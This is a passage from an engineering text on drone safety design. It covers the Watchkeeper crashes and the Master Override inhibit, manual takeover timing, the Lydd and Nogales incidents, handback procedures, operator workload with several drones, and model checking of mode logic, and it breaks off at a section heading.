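At 15:50:46.3 the aircraft reached 7 m. The next stage of the landing required a touchdown, which the computer had already recorded, so a quarter of a second later the tail pushed the nose down. The aircraft hit the runway at an angle of 35°, just over 100 m short of its planned touchdown point. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

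### Why the crew chose Master Override

The crew had no narrower way to suppress the recurring abort, but they could have waited. At the inquiry's figure of 6 kg of fuel an hour, WK006 could have flown for about seven more hours before reaching its landing reserve.

Several smaller pressures encouraged another attempt. The crew's landing slot ended at 16:00 and sunset was at 16:43. Neither the crew nor the ground team was used to recovering the aircraft in the dark. The captain felt pressed to finish within the crew's duty period, although about three hours of it remained. The crew also thought air traffic control was becoming agitated, but the recordings contain no sign of it. No other aircraft was due, so the controllers would probably have extended the slot.

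Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, listed weak supervision, experience from the WK031 crash and a poor understanding of the system among the influences on the decision in his comments on the authority's inquiry (2016). The officer who had authorised the flight came to the ground station to discuss the problem but did not put on a headset, so he could not talk it through fully with the crew. He had no specific training for the role. The inquiry panel found no evidence that anyone had formally assessed the risk of selecting Master Override, and it called the selection premature.

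Waiting for better weather might not have been enough. An hour after the crash, the cloud base had risen only to 200 ft, which would still have left cloud beneath an aircraft at the connect point. A call to Thales would have been more useful, because since 2013 the company had restricted its own landings at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the connect point. It had not told the Army, whose documents described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft and set no cloud limit for landing.

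The screens did little to correct the crew's understanding of the situation. The LAND STATUS TIMEOUT caution did not mention height, and the words "Air Jump", the software's name for a bounce, appeared only briefly on the second and third approaches. Someone who knew the landing logic would have understood from those words that the aircraft had registered a touchdown while more than 300 ft up. On the third approach the timeout caution appeared again, but the aircraft carried on, as a crew that had selected Master Override would expect.

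The panel classed Master Override as a contributory factor, meaning it made the accident more likely. It named three causal factors: the cloud, the use of laser heights at the connect point and the flawed software logic. This division of responsibility is fair, because a sound landing program would not have crashed the aircraft even with the protections inhibited. But the same cloud and logic had led only to go-arounds on the first two approaches.

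### The warning from WK031

WK031 had crashed at West Wales Airport a year earlier, on 16 October 2014. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* says a civilian crew was operating it. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the crew selected Master Override to make sure it landed before a storm arrived.

| | WK031 | WK006 |
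|---|---|---|
| Source of the false laser heights | Wet runway | Cloud |
| Height at which the touchdown window opened | 20 m | 110 m |
| What passed the touchdown test | A gust of wind | A dive to join the glide path |
| Result | Tail pushed the nose down in the air | Tail pushed the nose down in the air |

WK031's window opened at 20 m because of a backup rule. If the lasers fail or disagree after the underrun point and Master Override is on, the computer ignores them and opens the window at a GPS height of 20 m. This margin allows for errors in the GPS height. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft was still 10 to 15 ft above the ground when it registered a landing.

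In February 2015 the first inquiry's panel issued safety advice about the software. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft treated the software problem as a matter of capability, not safety. It thought the same weather was unlikely to recur, and expected that an aircraft with this fault would crash on the runway, where it would probably hurt nobody. Thales suggested possible changes, including a physical wheel sensor and different touchdown logic when Master Override was on. According to the Defence Safety Authority, the work stalled while Thales waited for the team, which was itself waiting for the full report. That report, the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), came out nine months after WK006 crashed.

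The team was right about where the aircraft would fall, but it mistakenly treated the weather as the hazard, when a gust or a dive could set off the same fault. Garwood wrote that even after the second inquiry, the panel did not understand the software well enough to say whether other triggers existed. A crew deciding whether to switch off 20 protections had a few minutes and far less information than the panel.

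### Four design rules, tested on WK006

An inhibit should be narrow, so that it removes only the protection causing trouble. If the crew had been able to inhibit the timeout alone, WK006 would still have registered a touchdown at 325 ft, but the abort for disagreeing altimeters would have remained active. That abort would have triggered at the underrun point, 21 s before the tail moved, and reset the false touchdown. A narrow inhibit would therefore have saved the aircraft on that approach. It might not have saved it on the next, because the altimeter abort had its own inhibit, and a crew that had already switched off two protections might well have switched off a third.

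Narrow inhibits also give operators more options to choose from. After two more Watchkeeper crashes in 2017, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, quoted by Janes, criticised "a disproportionate level of complexity" for those who fly the aircraft. A long list of inhibits, two of them wrongly named, adds to that complexity.

Inhibits should also expire automatically. If each had lasted for one approach, the Altitude Deviation inhibit would have ended with the first abort, and the second approach would have ended in a ground-proximity abort unless the crew had selected the inhibit again. A ground-proximity warning while the aircraft was still 110 m up would have pointed to the altimeters much more clearly than a timeout did. Expiry would not have prevented the crash, though, because the crew selected Master Override, the inhibit that led to it, during that same approach.

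It is better for Master Override to expire at a set event, such as the end of the approach, than after a fixed time. With a five-minute limit, it would have ended at 15:50:40, when the aircraft was about 17 m up. In a real emergency, that could restore the automatic aborts when a go-around was most dangerous.

The recorded data best support cross-checks that no inhibit can disable. If the computer had been unable to register a touchdown while the GPS or barometric height was above 20 m, it could not have registered WK006 as on the ground at 325 ft. The software already compared the lasers with GPS at the underrun point and again below 7 m, but not at the connect point, where it first used them. The two lasers also differed by more than the permitted 0.2 m on all three approaches. When the computer disqualified the lasers, it should also have discarded the touchdown that depended on them.

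Master Override can still serve its purpose with this kind of check in place. The crew wanted to stop the aircraft from abandoning its landing and had no reason to want it to lower its nose in mid-air. An inhibit can suppress an abort and still let the software check that the aircraft has landed before acting as though it has.

However, a 20 m limit would not have prevented the WK031 crash, because the aircraft was already below that height. It needed a more reliable way to detect touchdown, such as a switch on the main wheels. Watchkeeper's nosewheel has a switch that stops the laser and radar payloads from transmitting on the ground. But the nosewheel touches down last, so its switch cannot confirm a landing before the computer pushes the nose down.

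The screen should also show what an inhibit has suppressed, and why. When a specific Watchkeeper inhibit suppressed an abort, the crew saw a message that the landing had been aborted, although the aircraft was continuing. A more useful message on the first approach would have been "Ground-proximity abort suppressed: laser 0.5 m, GPS 110 m". On the third, "On ground at 325 ft" would have given the crew 57 s to press their own abort key, which Master Override left working. But a crew that has just decided to ignore warnings may ignore this one too, so a display is a weaker defence than a cross-check.

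### When to keep a blanket inhibit

Master Override may be worth keeping despite the loss of two aircraft. It was intended for landings in which a go-around would put lives at greater risk, and Garwood accepted that a crew might need it as a last resort, for example when fuel is low.

In such an emergency, switching off protections one at a time can take too long. The crew learns which one to switch off only after it has aborted a landing, and WK006 took nearly five minutes to return to the connect point after its first abort and nearly seven after its second. An aircraft with ten minutes of fuel could run out during these attempts and come down wherever its engine stopped. A bad landing on an empty runway is safer for people nearby than a glide into a village. By that standard, even WK006's crash would have been acceptable in an emergency, but it was a poor outcome for an aircraft with seven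 hours of fuel.

A blanket inhibit should therefore be available, but it should be behind a guard and apply to one landing only. The ground station can show the remaining fuel and how many more approaches it allows, so that the crew can see whether the inhibit is the last resort. When there is time, the crew should tell someone outside it why they need the inhibit before they select it. The operator's own abort and the checks on touchdown must stay active.

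The example drone can have two inhibits built on these lines. The first lets the operator inspect a structure from closer than the obstacle protection allows:

- It switches off obstacle braking in MANUAL and nothing else.
- It limits the speed to 0.5 m/s. With 2 s to react, 0.4 s of link delay and the braking distance, the drone stops within about 1.25 m, so the operator should not rely on stopping it by hand any closer than that.
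- It ends after 60 s or when the drone leaves MANUAL. Here a clock is safe, because the returning protection only stops the drone and lets the operator steer away.
- The screen shows the remaining time and the distance at which the drone would otherwise have braked.

The second is a guarded "land regardless" command for an almost empty battery. Suppose the drone is 10 m up with 3 Wh left. Descending at 1 m/s uses about 2 Wh, which leaves enough for 5 s of hovering. If a doubtful sensor reading halts the descent for longer than that, the motors stop in the air. The command prevents any automatic halt, but the operator can still steer the drone or stop the descent if somebody walks underneath. The drone still runs its usual checks that it has landed before it stops the motors.

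## Taking manual control and handing it back

When a protection is off, or none exists for the danger ahead, the operator may have to take over to prevent a crash. A takeover has five steps: the operator notices a problem, decides to act, gives the command, confirms that the drone has changed mode, and steers. The drone keeps flying throughout, so a designer can convert the delay at each step into the distance the drone travels.

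### The distance a takeover uses

Suppose the example drone is cruising at 15 m/s towards a mast. The operator takes over by moving the stick quickly, then lets the stick return to the centre, which makes the drone brake.

| Stage | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| The mast appears on the operator's screen | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| The operator notices it, decides to take over and moves the stick | 3 s | 45 m |
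| The command reaches the drone | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| The flight controller switches to MANUAL | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| The drone brakes at 3 m/s² | 5 s | 37.5 m |
| Total | 8.5 s | 90 m |

In general, the drone travels vT + v²/(2a) before it stops, where v is its speed, T the total delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. The operator's 3 s delay accounts for half of the 90 m. Halving both radio delays would save only 3 m, while each extra second of human reaction adds 15 m.

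The drone is already braking when confirmation arrives, so confirmation adds no distance to the table, but it matters if the takeover fails. Even when everything works, the screen first shows braking 0.5 s after the operator moves the stick. The mode display, which updates only at the next heartbeat, can take 1.5 s to change. A drone that missed the command would fly another 22.5 m in that time. The drone should report each mode change immediately so that the operator knows within about half a second whether to try again.

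Steering can also go wrong at first. *FleetScape* explains that operators have to keep translating the movement they want into an input that suits the drone's current heading. If the drone is flying towards the operator, pushing the stick right sends it to the operator's left. Centring the stick stops the drone whichever way it is facing, so in an urgent takeover the operator should brake before steering.

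### How long people take to respond

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on partly automated cars, defines takeover time as the interval between a request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. The 3 s in the table is comparable only if the drone sounds an alarm at the start of that time, because without an alarm the operator has to spot the problem first.

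*An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tested whether sound helped people respond to failures. Each of 32 participants, half of them licensed pilots, took charge of a simulated uncrewed aircraft for about 40 minutes. The engine or the heading control failed four times, and the correct response was to press one button. Without sound, the only warning of an engine failure was a number turning red, and a quarter of the participants in this condition did not respond within 5 s. Everyone who could hear an alarm and engine noise responded within that time. The experiment could not separate the effects of the two sounds.

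Sound didn't help with heading failures, where the warning came only after the aircraft was 10° off course. Three of the eight pilots without sound noticed the drift and pressed the button before the warning, but none of the pilots with sound did. Some participants evidently saw the drift but held the cursor over the button until the warning appeared. Operators may wait for an alarm even after they see the problem, so the alarm has to come early enough for waiting to be safe.

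These results suggest that 3 s is optimistic even for an operator who hears an alarm and has one obvious thing to do. They show that people can press a button within 5 s, but not how many can do it within 3 s, and taking over by stick is harder. Allowing 5 s raises the stopping distance to 120 m. The hazard analysis set the obstacle warning at 74 m by allowing 2 s for the operator to pause the drone. If the operator may have to take over instead, 120 m is a better warning distance.

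A small drone's sensors may not detect a mast that far away, in which case it has to fly more slowly. If the mast first becomes visible at distance R, the highest speed at which the drone can still stop is:

v = a × (√(T² + 2R/a) − T)

If R is 40 m and T is 5.5 s, which includes the operator's 5 s, the speed limit is about 6 m/s. Above that speed, the drone must be able to brake by itself.

Earlier warnings also improve what people do after they take over. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), which concerns alerts for drone controllers, draws on research in cars. Drivers who had less time reacted faster but drove worse. People generally preferred getting an explanation 30 s before a critical situation and a request to take over at 15 s over having no early alert. According to the paper, drone operators should benefit in the same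 way, although they usually have more information to take in. At cruise speed, the example drone covers 450 m in 30 s. It could give that much notice before entering an area of weak signal, but not before reaching a crane missing from its map.

### A successful takeover at Lydd

The AAIB (2021) established the timing of a takeover that prevented a crash. On 29 December 2020, a Tekever AR5 drone with a maximum take-off mass of 180 kg was circling near Lydd Airport in southern England when both engines stopped. The aircraft could not restart them in the air. A crew in a control station was supervising the flight, and an external pilot stood beside the runway with his own radio controller.

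The external pilot saw the nose drop further than usual and realised that he could no longer hear the engines. He tried the throttles but got no response. He first steered 17 s after the engine-off command, and 11 s later he switched to a manual mode in which the autopilot still stabilised the aircraft. He glided it to a normal landing on the runway.

The crew in the control station reported no alarm. They first noticed that the aircraft had left its planned track, where the external pilot had steered it. One of them then saw that both engines were at zero rpm. The mission commander called for the external pilot to take over, unaware that he already had. The engine readings on the screen did not change colour when something was wrong. Tekever, which built and operated the aircraft, later found that the system could produce several warnings in normal flight, so users might silence or ignore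 them.

The external pilot was unusually well placed to respond. He was watching and listening to the aircraft, he expected to take over for the landing, and he had extensive experience with radio-controlled models. He still took 17 s, partly because the loss of power was not immediately obvious. If the example drone's operator took that long, the drone would fly 300 m before stopping. Three seconds may be realistic for an alert operator with a clear alarm, but a designer cannot rely on it for a fault that triggers no alarm.

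The radio link that made the takeover possible probably also caused the emergency. According to the AAIB, electrical noise on board probably corrupted the data from the external pilot's receivers. The autopilot received 50 values a second for the ignition switch, and one wrong value was enough to stop both engines. The same thing had happened on the ground six months earlier. Tekever had then redesigned some of the hardware and recommended new software that would act only on ten engine-off values in a row, which delays a genuine command by about 0.2 s. It thought the hardware change had solved the problem, so it did not install the software on this aircraft until after the second failure.

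### The fuel lever at Nogales

At Nogales, US Customs and Border Protection was using a Predator B, a turboprop drone weighing up to 10,000 lb (about 4,500 kg), to patrol the border with Mexico. The pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, took control at a console that was set up to operate a camera. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the border agency, explains how switching consoles stopped the engine.

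The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. If the first failed, the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the second. Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what it was controlling.

| Lever position | When the console controls the aircraft | When the console controls the camera |
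|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. Before a transfer, the checklist required the pilot to match the second console's controls to the first, which meant moving this lever forward. If the pilot forgot, the middle position, which was normal for the camera, commanded the engine to stop once control transferred.

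In the early hours of 25 April 2006, the first console froze. The pilot phoned an instructor in a building across the ramp, then moved to the second console without using the checklist, although an avionics technician who could have helped with the checklist was present. The pilot transferred control with the lever still in the middle, and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display did not show engine data, because a camera operator did not need it. Another screen did, but it listed the data among several other warnings in no order of priority, and every fault produced the same tone. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had also frozen. It had not frozen, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis.

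With the engine stopped, the aircraft ran on battery power and switched off some equipment to save electricity, including its satellite link and the transponder that reports its identity and height to air traffic control. The pilot then sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route, which was a reasonable response to a failed console but did not help with a stopped engine. The aircraft followed the route as it glided down, until it was too low for the ground station's radio to reach it. It had no automatic way to reopen the fuel valve and restart the engine. It also descended below the 14,000 ft floor of its reserved airspace, and controllers could no longer track it. The pilot did not tell them it had left that airspace, and nobody declared an emergency. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

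The lost-link route would have been a poor way to abort the flight even with the engine running, because if the crew could not restore the link, the aircraft would fly a loop until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it. The NTSB found that the planners had paid too little attention to keeping the route away from people and property, and recommended considering a route to a safe place for a crash landing.

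NTSB's *Unmanned Aircraft Crash Near Nogales International Airport* (2007) lists the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. The border agency had allowed this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which had no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B.

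There is also good evidence that the design made the mistake more likely. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft, an Altair operated by the US Coast Guard, had stopped after a change of console cut off its fuel, though the crew restarted it. The border agency's consoles had frozen nine times in the three months before the Nogales crash, including twice before take-off that day, and pilots who change consoles more often have more chances to forget a lever. Staff usually restarted the system without finding the cause. Before the last flight, they also swapped the main processor boards between the consoles, which may have moved the fault to the backup.

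After the crash, the border agency or its contractor proposed an interlock that would block a transfer of control while the two consoles' lever positions did not match. The NTSB could not judge how effective it would be because neither organisation had released the design details. The NTSB recommended changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and to rank warnings by urgency.

Even with an interlock between consoles, a pilot can move the wrong lever at the console in control. In June 2020, an MQ-9 Reaper, the military version of the Predator B, crashed just after take-off from Syracuse, New York. US Air Force investigators found that the pilot had meant to move the flap lever but moved the condition lever, which cut off the fuel. An MQ-9 operator in the Seychelles had also shut down an engine with the condition lever in April 2012. A lever that can stop the engine in flight needs a distinctive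 shape and a guard, and the software should require a second, separate action before it cuts off the fuel.

### Making the transfer smooth

Control engineers call a switch between controllers without a sudden jump "bumpless transfer". The new controller's first command should match what the aircraft is already doing. For example, in a mode where the throttle lever sets the thrust directly, a lever at 80% of the hovering thrust makes the drone accelerate downwards at about 2 m/s², so it drops 4 m in the first 2 s. With the lever at zero, it drops almost 20 m in the same time.

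The software can soften the change by blending the two commands:

u(t) = s + (u₀ − s) × (1 − t/τ)

Here u₀ is the automation's last command, s is the command from the operator's lever, t is the time since the transfer and τ is the blending time. After τ, the command comes entirely from the lever. Blending removes the jolt but does not correct a badly placed lever. With a blending time of 0.5 s and the throttle at zero, the drone still starts to fall within half a second. Blending also delays useful commands, and would add nearly 4 m to the stopping distance when braking from 15 m/s.

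The software should check the console's controls before handing control to the pilot. It can refuse the transfer if the throttle differs from the current thrust by more than, say, 10%. It should compare the lever with the thrust the aircraft is producing, because a frozen console may report a false lever position. If it refuses, it must tell the pilot which control does not match, and the autopilot must be able to fly the aircraft while the pilot adjusts that control. If the automation has failed, refusing the transfer could be worse than a jolt, so the pilot needs a guarded way to take control anyway.

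Fuel valves and motor switches should follow the rule suggested after the Orca crash, under which the software acts only when somebody moves the switch. At Nogales, this would have kept the fuel valve open even though the pilot skipped the checklist. Unlike an interlock, the rule lets an urgent takeover proceed. However, it can leave the lever at "fuel off" while the engine is running, and a pilot who later notices this may not know whether the valve is open. The screen should show the mismatch until the pilot moves the lever to the correct position.

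Most takeovers are simpler on a quadcopter because they can start from HOLD. A hovering drone has zero speed and constant height, and centred sticks in MANUAL command the same state, so its motion doesn't change when the operator takes over. In a planned takeover, the example drone stops in HOLD, and the operator checks the heading and centres the sticks before it enters MANUAL. Even if this takes 17 s, hovering uses only about 3 Wh. In an emergency, the operator can still take over at full speed by moving the stick. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle instead of hovering, but its controls must still match its speed, height and bank angle.

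### Handing control back

After a takeover, the mission policy may lack the information that made the operator step in, such as the position of a crane that is not on its map. The ground station should therefore let the operator resume the interrupted leg, skip to a later one or load a revised plan. It should also show the route from the drone's current position, because that part was not in the original plan.

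The drone also has to check its energy again. Suppose it had 100 Wh when the operator took over, and the operator used 35 Wh hovering for three minutes of close inspection. The rest of the mission is 2 km long and ends 1.5 km from home. In still air, flying those 3.5 km and landing takes 57 Wh, or 74 Wh with the 30% margin. The drone had enough energy for this at the takeover, but with 65 Wh left it now fails the check. It can still fly home if it skips some of the remaining legs.

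For the example drone, a handback works as follows:

1. The operator selects HOLD, and the drone stops.
2. The operator chooses a plan and the point at which the drone will rejoin it. The ground station displays the route and the plan's version number.
3. The drone checks its position fix, its link, its energy and the route to that point. It refuses the handback if a failsafe or protection is active, or if an inhibit is still switched on.
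4. The operator sends the handback command with the version number. If the drone has a different version in memory, it rejects the command.
5. The drone enters MISSION and reports the change. It flies at 3 m/s for the first 5 s, so that an operator who sees it going the wrong way can stop it within about 12 m, even with the full 3 s reaction.

Some of these checks need human judgement. The drone can calculate its energy, but it may not be able to detect whether a person who walked under its route has moved away. The confirmation prompt should refer to the operator's reason for the takeover, if they gave one, because operators soon start confirming a general "Are you sure?" out of habit.

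Handing back control needs its own command because other actions, such as releasing the stick, are ambiguous. The operator may want to hover, may have put the controller down to answer a radio call, or may have collapsed. Familiar commands can also be ambiguous, as WK006's crew found when they repeated LAND.

A drone in MANUAL cannot hover forever, so automatic handback may be justified when the operator stops responding. The drone does not have to resume its mission, however. The example drone stays in place while the operator is silent, and its usual low-battery return then brings it home.

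Handovers between people need similar care. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff took experts through scenarios in a NASA tabletop study of large cargo drones. Such an exercise can expose missing steps, but it cannot measure how well people carry out a handover under pressure. The Lydd crew followed a useful practice when two pilots changed over before the landing. The outgoing pilot stayed to help, and noticed that the engines had stopped.

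### One operator, several drones

Researchers call the number of robots one person can manage "fan-out". A simple estimate divides activity time (how long a drone can work after receiving attention) by interaction time (how long that attention takes). If an inspection drone can work for 120 s and then needs 20 s of attention while the others continue, the estimate is six drones. The result depends heavily on the task, and *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes a universal limit impractical.

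Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it. After a small decrease in the number of drones, participants tended to report a workload as high as before, or higher than usual for that number. An operator who has just lost one of several drones may therefore need time to recover, even with fewer to watch. However, the participants only watched the drones and did not command or steer them.

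The most favourable evidence comes from *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), which simulated drone deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. The trial plan called for pilots from the delivery company Wing to supervise either 25 to 30 or 80 to 100 drones in flight. The pilots had to watch for crewed aircraft and bad weather and pause operations if necessary. Their estimated workload generally stayed in the normal range, and their awareness of the situation was good or very good. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

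That conclusion is too broad. Only six pilots flew the trial with the most drones, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. They always did that trial second, so practice may have offset the extra difficulty. The researchers also worked with Wing and used its simulator and procedures. The study does support the narrower claim that trained pilots can monitor a large, highly automated fleet when their main intervention is to pause it. Manual control is different because a pilot can steer only one drone at a time, whereas a single command can pause 100.

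According to *GURU* (2026), field studies for the US defence research agency DARPA found that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but their workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Aerospace America reported that when NASA researchers simulated the supervision of several aircraft at once, operators consistently said they could not do it without more automation of routine tasks. NASA and the aircraft developer Wisk have since run a simulation in which one person supervised three aircraft. The measurements included response times, task delays and workload, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*.

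*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (*Drones*, December 2025) bears on whether operators stay alert when a drone does more of the flying. It compares 16 flights within the pilot's sight with three flights beyond it that were more autonomous. Observers rated the pilots' awareness as highly effective on all three, slightly better than on the other 16. But only two pilots took part, in good weather, and each flight involved a single drone. For the measures of pilot performance, the study had a 19% to 61% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an effect of the assumed size. The paper calls its findings preliminary. They offer little guidance on how autonomy affects awareness, and none on how many drones one person can supervise.

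None of these studies settles what happens when two drones need a manual takeover at the same time. Suppose each drone needs one minute of manual control per hour, at random. With six drones, the chance that at least one other drone needs the operator at any given moment of a takeover is about 8%. With 20 drones, it is about 27%. These figures are too low because real problems often share a cause. A gust front or radio interference can affect every drone within seconds, as happened at the Melbourne drone show.

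A fleet is therefore safe only if each drone can wait for its operator. This matters more than the operator's average workload, even where the law allows one person to fly several drones. When the operator takes over one of the example drones, the others should continue along legs the operator has already approved and enter HOLD only when they need a decision. If they all stopped at once, each would use 35 Wh waiting through a three-minute takeover. When two drones need help, the ground station should show the one with less time left at the top of the screen.

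An operator supervising several drones also has to select the right one before taking over, a step the Melbourne pilot missed at first. The example drone's ground station should have a "hold all" button that needs no selection. For manual control, the station should show the selected drone's name beside its video, and the drone should flash its lights when the operator selects it. Changing the selection must not transfer a stick movement to another drone, so the operator has to centre the sticks first. The previously selected drone goes into HOLD.

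## Specifying the mode logic and proving it

The example drone now has a priority table of 12 rows, a handback procedure and rules for losing and regaining the link. Each rule looks sensible alone, and a designer could check the 66 pairs of rows by hand, but more than two rows can apply at once. If any combination of rows is possible, there are 4,096 combinations, and the right response also depends on what the drone was doing beforehand. To check them all, the designer has to write the rules in a form that a computer can search.

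### A state machine for the drone

A state machine lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. The drone's state includes its mode and anything else that changes its response to a command. The rules need to distinguish only four battery levels: enough to continue, enough only to get home with the margin, enough only to land with the margin, and empty. The link may be steady, restored but not yet steady, or lost. The drone also has or lacks a position fix, detects an obstacle or doesn't, and is inside or outside the inner fence. With six modes, that makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 576 states. Each state can meet 4,096 combinations of events, which makes about 2.4 million cases.

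A model checker is a program that works through such cases. It starts from the drone's initial state, applies every possible combination of events, and repeats this from each new state until no more appear. If it reaches a state that breaks a rule, it prints the sequence of events that led there, called a counterexample. If it finishes without finding a counterexample, no sequence of events in the model can break the rule, however long the flight. A flight test covers only one sequence. Rushby wrote in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002) that such tools routinely examined tens of millions of states, so the drone's model is small by comparison.

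### Statements about time

The rules need a language that can express order and timing. Temporal logic treats a flight as a sequence of steps and adds a few operators to ordinary statements such as "the mode is RETURN".

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | p stays true until q is true, and q must become true eventually |
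| p W q | p stays true until q is true, or for ever if q never is |

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes safety properties ("bad things never happen") from liveness properties ("good things will eventually happen"). Liveness alone is too weak for an abort, because a drone that took an hour to enter RETURN would still satisfy it. Timed logics add a deadline. For example, F≤2 p means that p becomes true within two steps.

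All these formulas describe one flight at a time, so they cannot express that the operator can always take over, whether or not the operator does so. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a statement needs a branching logic, where AG EF p means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to p. This is a weak guarantee for an operator in a hurry, since the continuation may take many steps.

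### Five properties to prove

| Property | Formal version |
|---|---|
| An abort takes effect within 0.1 s of reaching the drone | G(abort → F≤2 abort_mode) |
| The mission never resumes unasked | G(abort → X((mode ≠ MISSION) W resume)) |
| No state ignores the operator | G(takeover → X(steerable ∨ mode = TERMINATE)) |
| Simultaneous events have one outcome | For every state and every combination of events, the rules give exactly one next state |
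| No single fault can terminate the flight | G(mode = TERMINATE → (ordered ∨ outside ∨ faults ≥ 2)) |

The arrow means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". One step lasts 50 ms, and "abort_mode" stands for HOLD, RETURN, LAND or TERMINATE. "Steerable" means the sticks can move the drone in at least one direction. It requires only one because the drone may be braking for an obstacle or landing on a low battery when the operator takes over. "Ordered" means the operator has given the guarded termination command, and "outside" means the drone has actually crossed the outer fence.

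The 0.1 s deadline starts when the command reaches the drone. If the original message and two resends get lost, the third resend leaves the ground station after 1.5 s and takes another 0.2 s to arrive. The operator may therefore wait 1.8 s, while the drone flies 27 m, even though the drone meets the deadline.

The priority table fails three of these checks:

- An operator who is flying in MANUAL, with only enough energy to get home, orders HOLD. The drone refuses, but the table doesn't specify what happens next. If the drone stays in MANUAL, the abort has had no effect. It should hold for 5 s and then return, as it does when the battery itself triggers the return.
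- An observer at another ground station orders HOLD in the same step as the operator takes over. Both are new commands and have the same rank, and the sequence numbers of two stations are not comparable, so the result depends on which message the code reads first. The abort property requires HOLD, while the takeover property requires a drone that responds to the sticks. The designer has to choose. Here the station in control should win, because its operator could cancel the hold anyway, and the abort property needs an exception for this case.
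- One false reading from the termination system's position source stops the motors while the drone is well inside the fence. The table accepted this risk. To remove it, the termination system needs three position sources and should act when two agree. One false reading then cannot trigger termination, and one dead source cannot prevent it.

The last repair works only if the sources fail independently. Radio interference could cause errors in three satellite receivers at once, which would be three faults in the model. A corrupted radio message is also a fault, as the engine stoppage at Lydd showed, so the termination command should consist of at least two separate messages.

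### The mission that restarts itself

Suppose an early version of the drone's software contains the rule "resume the last mission when the link returns". The programmer added it for surveys where hills block the link. The operator aborts an inspection and the drone enters RETURN. On the way home, the link drops. When it comes back, the drone turns round and resumes the inspection.

This breaks the second property in the table. In words, after any abort the drone must stay out of MISSION until the operator tells it to resume. The formula is:

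G(abort → X((mode ≠ MISSION) W resume))

- G applies the rule to every abort in the flight, including one that follows an earlier abort and resumption.
- "abort →" limits it to what follows an abort.
- X starts the obligation one step later, because the drone is still in MISSION at the moment the command arrives.
- "mode ≠ MISSION" allows every other mode, so the operator can still take over or land.
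- "W resume" keeps the obligation in force until the operator hands control back. With U in place of W, the property would fail whenever the drone landed without resuming, which is a perfectly good end to an aborted flight.

"Resume" must mean a handback that the drone accepts. If a refused handback counted, it would end the obligation, and the drone could later restart the mission by itself without violating the formula.

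Checking the property requires a flag in the model that records whether an abort is outstanding. An abort sets the flag and an accepted handback clears it. The checker searches for any state in which the flag is set and the mode is MISSION. The shortest path to such a state has three events, each of which takes effect at the following step.

| Step | Mode | Link | Abort outstanding | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
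| 0 | MISSION | Up | No | The operator orders Return |
| 1 | RETURN | Up | Yes | The link drops |
| 2 | RETURN | Down | Yes | The link comes back |
| 3 | MISSION | Up | Yes | None needed: the property has failed |

An obvious repair is to resume only if the lost link was what interrupted the mission. The software records the reason each time it changes mode, and the counterexample disappears. But the checker finds another:

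1. The link drops during the mission. After 3 s the drone enters HOLD and records "lost link" as the reason.
2. Contact returns but is not yet steady. The operator sees a helicopter and orders HOLD, which the drone accepts immediately.
3. The drone is already in HOLD, so its mode does not change and the recorded reason is still "lost link".
4. The link becomes steady, and the drone resumes its mission towards the helicopter.

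A tester could easily miss this sequence, because ordering HOLD when the drone is already in HOLD seems to do nothing.

A better repair is to delete the rule, so that a returning link never changes the mode. Surveys behind hills still work, because the drone stays in MISSION during an approved gap and has nothing to resume. A small version of the model is enough to check this. It has three modes (MISSION, HOLD and RETURN), two link states and the flag, which give 12 combinations. The search reaches ten of them and cannot reach the two that have the drone in MISSION with an abort outstanding, whether the link is up or down, so the property holds.

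### What NASA found in a pilot-in-control requirement

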